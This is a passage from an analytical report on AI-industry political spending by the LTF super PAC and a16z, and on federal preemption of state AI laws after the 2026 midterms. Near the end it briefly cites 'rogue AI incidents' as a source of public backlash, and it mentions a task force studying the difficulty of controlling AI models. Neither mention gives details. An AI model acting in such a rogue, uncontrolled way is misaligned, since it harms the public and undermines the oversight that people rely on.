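If LTF still had about $35 million, it could have paid for its entire 2026 campaign without the $25 million that a16z's founders gave in February. If it had $20 million, it would have had to spend about $5 million less without the gift, roughly the amount it spent on Graham. In either case, most of the February money, or an equal amount from LTF's pooled account, was still available for a later election.

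Crypto super PACs also kept a large reserve, having spent about $170 million of roughly $260 million, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). White argues that their influence depends on legislators' fear of them, and that Brown's victory gave legislators less reason to fear them. The same may be true of LTF after South Carolina, but a group with at least $20 million can still threaten an individual House member in a primary.

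### Federal preemption in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the federal law that LTF wants. It had rejected preemption twice in 2025, and President Trump's executive order had left the state laws in force.

The administration had also used informal pressure, for example to try to stop Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill in Utah. Axios describes the bill as an early target of the administration's campaign against state regulation. After winning in June, Fiefia said he planned to keep working on AI policy in the state Senate.

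By autumn, the White House was paying more attention to AI risks. Hashim and Irwin report that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on AI's risks in cybersecurity and biology and on the difficulty of controlling AI models. It also assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up ways to report AI incidents.

a16z had left incident reporting out of its plan for a federal law, so the task force's work was a step towards stricter rules than the firm had proposed. The work could also help the case for preemption, because one of the main objections to overriding state laws has been that the federal government had nothing comparable to replace them with. A federal reporting system would answer part of that objection, especially if reporting were compulsory.

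Any preemption bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. The outgoing Republican majorities could still try to attach one to other legislation in December, though they failed to do that a year earlier.

From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto those that pass, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. LTF will therefore need support from Democrats, and Ted Lieu's objection to "preempting with nothing" suggests they will want more in exchange than a16z has offered.

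Hashim and Irwin concluded in October that overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard was untenable. The election strengthens their conclusion, but supporters of strict rules don't have a clear path to passing them either, because they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

If neither side can pass a law, state rules will remain. Rogelberg wrote in June that a slow Congress favours LTF, while a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First. That is only half convincing, because a slow Congress allows the patchwork to grow. Delay helps LTF avoid strict federal rules but also prevents it from getting the law it was founded to promote.

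LTF's relations with the new majority are probably better than the crypto industry's. Politico, as excerpted by Political Wire, reported that Democrats resented crypto lobbyists after the campaign against Brown. LTF did not spend against any Democrat in the general election, and it spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats over the whole cycle. But it also spent about $5 million trying to help Republicans keep a Senate seat that Democrats won. Hashim and Irwin expected LTF to adopt a much more partisan plan for 2028. Such a plan would make it harder to win Democratic votes for preemption in the meantime.

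### Election money and other influences

The order of events helps separate LTF's influence from a16z's lobbying. LTF had barely begun spending when Trump signed his executive order, so any influence a16z had on the order probably came from direct access to officials. The White House, not LTF, led the later attempt to stop Fiefia's bill.

Donations can help people get access. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request described the members as donors. But the members were supporters of political campaigns in general, and the founders of a16z already had access to Trump's White House without LTF.

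LTF's spending is more likely to have affected legislators' willingness to propose AI rules. The attack on Bores may have made some of them more cautious, but nobody has identified a federal bill that a member dropped because of it. The general election provides little further evidence of such an effect. Some candidates were instead competing to look stricter on AI, as Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who went on to win a Senate seat in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

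Public opinion better explains that competition. By early September, both parties had spent millions on advertisements attacking data centres, according to Javaid (2026) in *Voters are fed up with data centers*. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres also helped Democrats win important races.

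The ballot measures are strong evidence of voters' views on data centres, but much weaker evidence of their views on preemption. Someone can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without having a view on whether states or Congress should regulate AI models. Legislators may not make this distinction when they vote on an AI bill, so hostility to data centres could still make preemption harder to pass.

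Hashim and Irwin also blame LTF's difficulties on what they call "rogue AI incidents" in the months before the election, and on the backlash that followed. The task force's interest in controlling AI models probably stems more from these incidents than from either network's spending. The incidents cannot explain all of the public's hostility, because Sledge describes opinion turning against AI and data centres over a year.

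States also continued to act while Congress did not. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. They modelled their case on an earlier consumer-protection lawsuit against Meta. The preemption in a16z's plan for a federal law would probably not have stopped this lawsuit, because the plan would have let states enforce their consumer-protection laws against AI companies.
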